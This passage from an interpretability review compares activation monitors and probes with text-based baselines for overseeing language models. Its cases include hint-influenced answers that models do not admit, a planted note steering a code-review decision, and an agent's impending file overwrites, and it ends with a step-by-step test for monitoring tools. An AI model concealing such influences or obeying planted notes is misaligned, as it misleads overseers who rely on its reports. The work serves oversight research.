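Other comparisons of insiders with outsiders are also mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, using 23,944 examples about either model. For both models, the outsider predicted these changes as well as the model itself did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with almost the same pair of models, on the narrower task of predicting the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that on varied tasks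 a model needs more training before privileged information helps.

### The same words in a different run

Comparing two models changes both the weights and the way text is represented. Oldfield and colleagues used one model and changed only which run the monitor read from. Their main task was the one described earlier, judging whether a story's narrator was in the wrong. They ran the model on every story with and without the user's hint. The label is "yes" if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there, and "no" if it gave that answer both times.

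The monitor is the model itself with a small set of extra trainable weights, which switch on only after the conversation has ended. It can use the stored results of the earlier computation at every layer but can't alter them. It then answers whether the model's answer would have been different without the hint. The researchers trained separate monitors under four conditions:

- *Original.* The monitor reads the computation that produced the answer.
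- *System prompted.* The model processes the same conversation again, under a system prompt stating that it is a replay.
- *Serialized.* The model processes the same words again, packed into a single user message with tags marking who wrote what.
- *Paraphrased.* The model processes a reworded story, followed by the original answer.

All four monitors had to predict the label from the original run. A small gap between them would mean little if this kind of monitor couldn't read internal states, so the researchers tested that separately. They added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token, or subtracted it, and trained monitors to report whether it had been added or subtracted. The monitors succeeded even though the text gave no clue.

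The table gives AUROCs for whether the hint changed the answer.

| What the prediction uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased run | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized run | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted run | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
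| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computation helped only slightly. Its largest gain over the best of the three altered runs was 0.014, on Qwen3-32B. On Gemma-4-12B, the gain over either replay of the same words was small enough to be due to chance.

These replays are a demanding comparison because they still use the same model. When a model rereads its own transcript, its activations may reflect how it tends to answer such questions, which is information that a text reader without access to the model lacks. So the 0.014 measures what the original run adds to a rerun of the same model, not what activations add to text. Karvonen and colleagues give a rough idea of what text alone can do on stories of this kind. With just the transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 67% of the Qwen3-8B answers that a hint had changed and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. They used a different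 model and built their dataset differently, so the two sets of results can't be subtracted from each other.

The row for answer probabilities uses only the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers, so it needs no trained monitor. If the model gave the hinted answer only a slightly higher probability, it probably would have answered differently without the hint. On Qwen3-32B, this difference scored within 0.02 of the original-run monitor.

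It isn't a dependable substitute, though. In a second task, the model had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and a note planted in the data told it to accept. Both methods were used to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer probabilities did slightly better than the monitor, 0.82 against 0.80, but that difference could be chance. The monitor also had less than half as much training data there as on the other tasks.

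### When a rewording changes the label

Oldfield and colleagues also looked separately at stories whose label changed when they were paraphrased. All the runs in the test gave the hinted answer, so a changed label means that the new wording changed what the model would answer without the hint. This happened in 13% to 17% of test cases, depending on the model.

Every predictor did worse on these cases than on the others, and the answer probabilities did much worse, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower. The original-run monitor had the highest average score for all four models, often by a wider margin than it had overall. A predictor that depends only on the gist of a story can't do well here, because the two wordings of each story have the same gist but opposite labels. So the original-run monitor must have picked up something about how the model responds to the exact wording.

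As with the disagreements between models, the researchers picked these cases by their labels, using extra runs that an overseer wouldn't normally have. The comparison helps explain where the small overall gain comes from, but an overseer shouldn't expect the larger gain on ordinary traffic.

Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on runs *without* the hint to predict whether adding it would change the answer. On Qwen3-14B, the original run again gave better predictions than the altered runs. Because these runs contained no hint, the advantage can't depend entirely on traces of the model using one. The monitors may partly be detecting how firmly the model leans towards one answer, but the researchers don't claim to know what explains the advantage.

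### Predicting an action before the model writes it

A tool that gives its reading before the output exists can't be copying the output's text. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Raphael Sarfati of the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether a coding agent's activations reveal that its next command will change a file that existed before the agent started.

After every command, a program compared each file's contents with a snapshot from the start, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the text. The probe reads activations at the token that opens a tool call, before the model has written any of the command. Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, such as another Python script, from a similar point in a different session. On 350 commands from code repositories that the probe had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.986.

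The pairing was a response to an earlier failure. In a first version, the agent also had a dedicated editing tool, and a probe scored 0.981. But nearly all the overwrites used that tool, so knowing only which tool the agent was about to use was enough to score 0.959. Sarfati removed the editing tool and collected the data again.

The second probe's errors suggest that it responds to an intention to edit an existing file, while the label records what happened on the disk. Most of its false alarms were attempted edits that failed, for example because a search pattern didn't match. Most of the edits it missed were indirect, such as those made by running a script that rewrites files as a side effect. It also flagged 60% of edits to files that the agent had created itself, which are labeled harmless.

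### Whether the text baseline had as much to read

Sarfati also compared the probe with text readers on the 156 test commands that followed written reasoning. The probe scored 0.994, while a language model that judged the reasoning and a classifier that counts words each scored 0.893. But the text readers had only the reasoning from the current step, plus a short description of the setting for the language model, while the activations could reflect the whole session.

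One of Sarfati's examples shows how much that matters. The agent wrote a script to edit some files, ran it from the wrong directory, and then reasoned that it should "Rerun without that." The judge put the chance of an overwrite at 20%, but the probe correctly flagged the command. Anyone who had read the previous command would have known that rerunning it meant editing the files. The earlier session was also available for the 194 commands with no reasoning, where the probe scored 0.978. The study is good evidence that the probe gives early warning, but the comparison with text readers doesn't show that the probe has information the transcript lacks.

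*Why2Speak*, which predicts whether a model will intervene in a conversation, has the same problem in one of its three comparisons with a word-count baseline.

| Where the probe reads | Text the probe could reflect | Text the baseline had | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Prompt | Prompt | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| After the reasoning | Prompt and reasoning | Prompt | 0.976 | 0.631 |
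| A model trained to decide without reasoning | Prompt | Prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The second row has the mismatch. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still did no better than the baseline. It improved sharply only at the end, when the model may well have already written down its conclusion. In the third row, the probe and the baseline had the same text at the same moment, yet the gap is just as large. That model was about to give its decision in the next token, so the probe was probably reading the output one step early. The baseline was also just a word counter, which can't work out what a neural network will decide, so this gap doesn't show what a better reader of the text would miss.

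*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cut the baseline's text at the same character as the probe's and found a smaller advantage. Probes could predict the type of event in a story at least four events ahead, but they beat both of the main text predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (where 1 is perfect).

A baseline can also use the model's output probabilities. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and used a program to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer. In the kinetic energy question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 joules whatever the floor area, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the floor grew from 10 to 80 square metres. A probe had to predict, before the model answered,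 which problems would show such large drops.

The activation probe's AUROC was 0.760, against 0.651 for a classifier that used the words of the problem and 0.727 for one trained on the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities. With 135 problems, the interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.07 to 0.14. Adding activations to a model that combined nine simpler measurements raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain just included zero. Mishra and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison as the default, with a baseline trained on the same labels and both predictors scored on the same resampled cases.

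### An ordered test

These experiments suggest a test for any tool said to reveal something about how a model works. Most of the steps depend on earlier ones, so their order matters.

1. *Fix the target without using the output.* Researchers can rerun the model without the hint, compare files before and after, or set the cause at random. If the claim is about what produced a reply, a judge's opinion of that reply isn't a suitable label.
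2. *Fix the moment of use.* Someone has to decide when the tool must give its reading. Everything the model writes after that moment is off limits.
3. *List what the tool can see by then.* For activations, this is the entire context up to that token, including system prompts, earlier commands and any reasoning. The list should also include the model's weights, if the tool is built from them, and any labelled examples.
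4. *Match the baseline to the list.* It needs the same text and the same labelled examples, and it should be the strongest reader that someone could run instead. If the overseer could get the output probabilities, the baseline should have those too.
5. *Measure what the tool adds to the baseline.* This means comparing the baseline with the baseline and tool together, using the formulas for added information given earlier.
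6. *Test where the output and the target part.* The best cases look alike but have different labels. Researchers should select them by what is visible at the moment of use, so that the score applies to future cases that look the same. Where such cases are rare, researchers can create them, as Jayabahu did by redrawing the code for every trial.
7. *Include a positive control.* The tool should have to find something that the researchers put into the activations themselves. Otherwise a poor result could mean that the activations contain nothing more or that the tool can't read them.

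### The test applied to the thousand runs

In the earlier example, an engineer has 1,000 hinted questions and a tool that flags 180 of the 240 unadmitted changes and 70 of the 700 unchanged runs. First, the engineer reruns every question without the hint to identify the 300 changed answers. Suppose the engineer wants to use the tool after the model has answered and reported on the hint, but before anyone relies on the answer. If the tool reads activations from the end of that exchange, its input can contain information about the question, the hint, the answer and the self-report.

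A matched baseline needs all of these. It can check whether the answer matches the hint, which is true in 500 runs. Sixty of those include an admission, leaving 440 doubtful runs. The hint changed the answer in 240 of the doubtful runs and left it unchanged in 200. A good text reader can also estimate which questions are hard enough that the model probably needed help. Suppose it marks 220 of the 440 as hard, and the hint changed the answer in 180 of those and in 60 of the others.

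| What the baseline uses | Uncertainty left | What the tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| The self-report | 0.77 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Also whether the answer matches the hint | 0.44 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Also how hard the question looks | 0.34 bits | 0.11 or 0.06 bits |

The second row assumes that the tool's false alarms are spread evenly over the unchanged runs, so 20 of them fall among the 440. The last row has two figures because the result depends on where the flags fall. If the tool is equally accurate on hard and easy questions, it adds 0.11 bits. If all its flags in the 440 runs are on hard questions, it adds only 0.06 bits, because it mostly repeats the reader's judgement. Using only the first row would overstate what the tool adds by a factor of two to four.

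The sixth step should also use the 440 doubtful runs. In each, the model gave the hinted answer and didn't admit to any influence, so the answer and the self-report can't help tell these runs apart. The tool that copies the self-report and the rule that checks for a match therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5. The text reader scores 0.775 and the engineer's tool 0.825. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 0.10, so even 440 cases are barely enough to show which is better by itself.

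The engineer can also test whether the tool depends on the run that produced the answer by having the model process the same words under a different system prompt and training a second tool on those activations. If the second tool adds just as much, the first one's success isn't evidence that it detected traces of that run. As a positive control, the engineer can add a vector to the activations in a random half of the runs and train the same kind of tool to identify those runs. A tool that passes can detect at least one internal change that the text doesn't reveal, though a hint may leave a much fainter trace than a vector the engineer chose and scaled.
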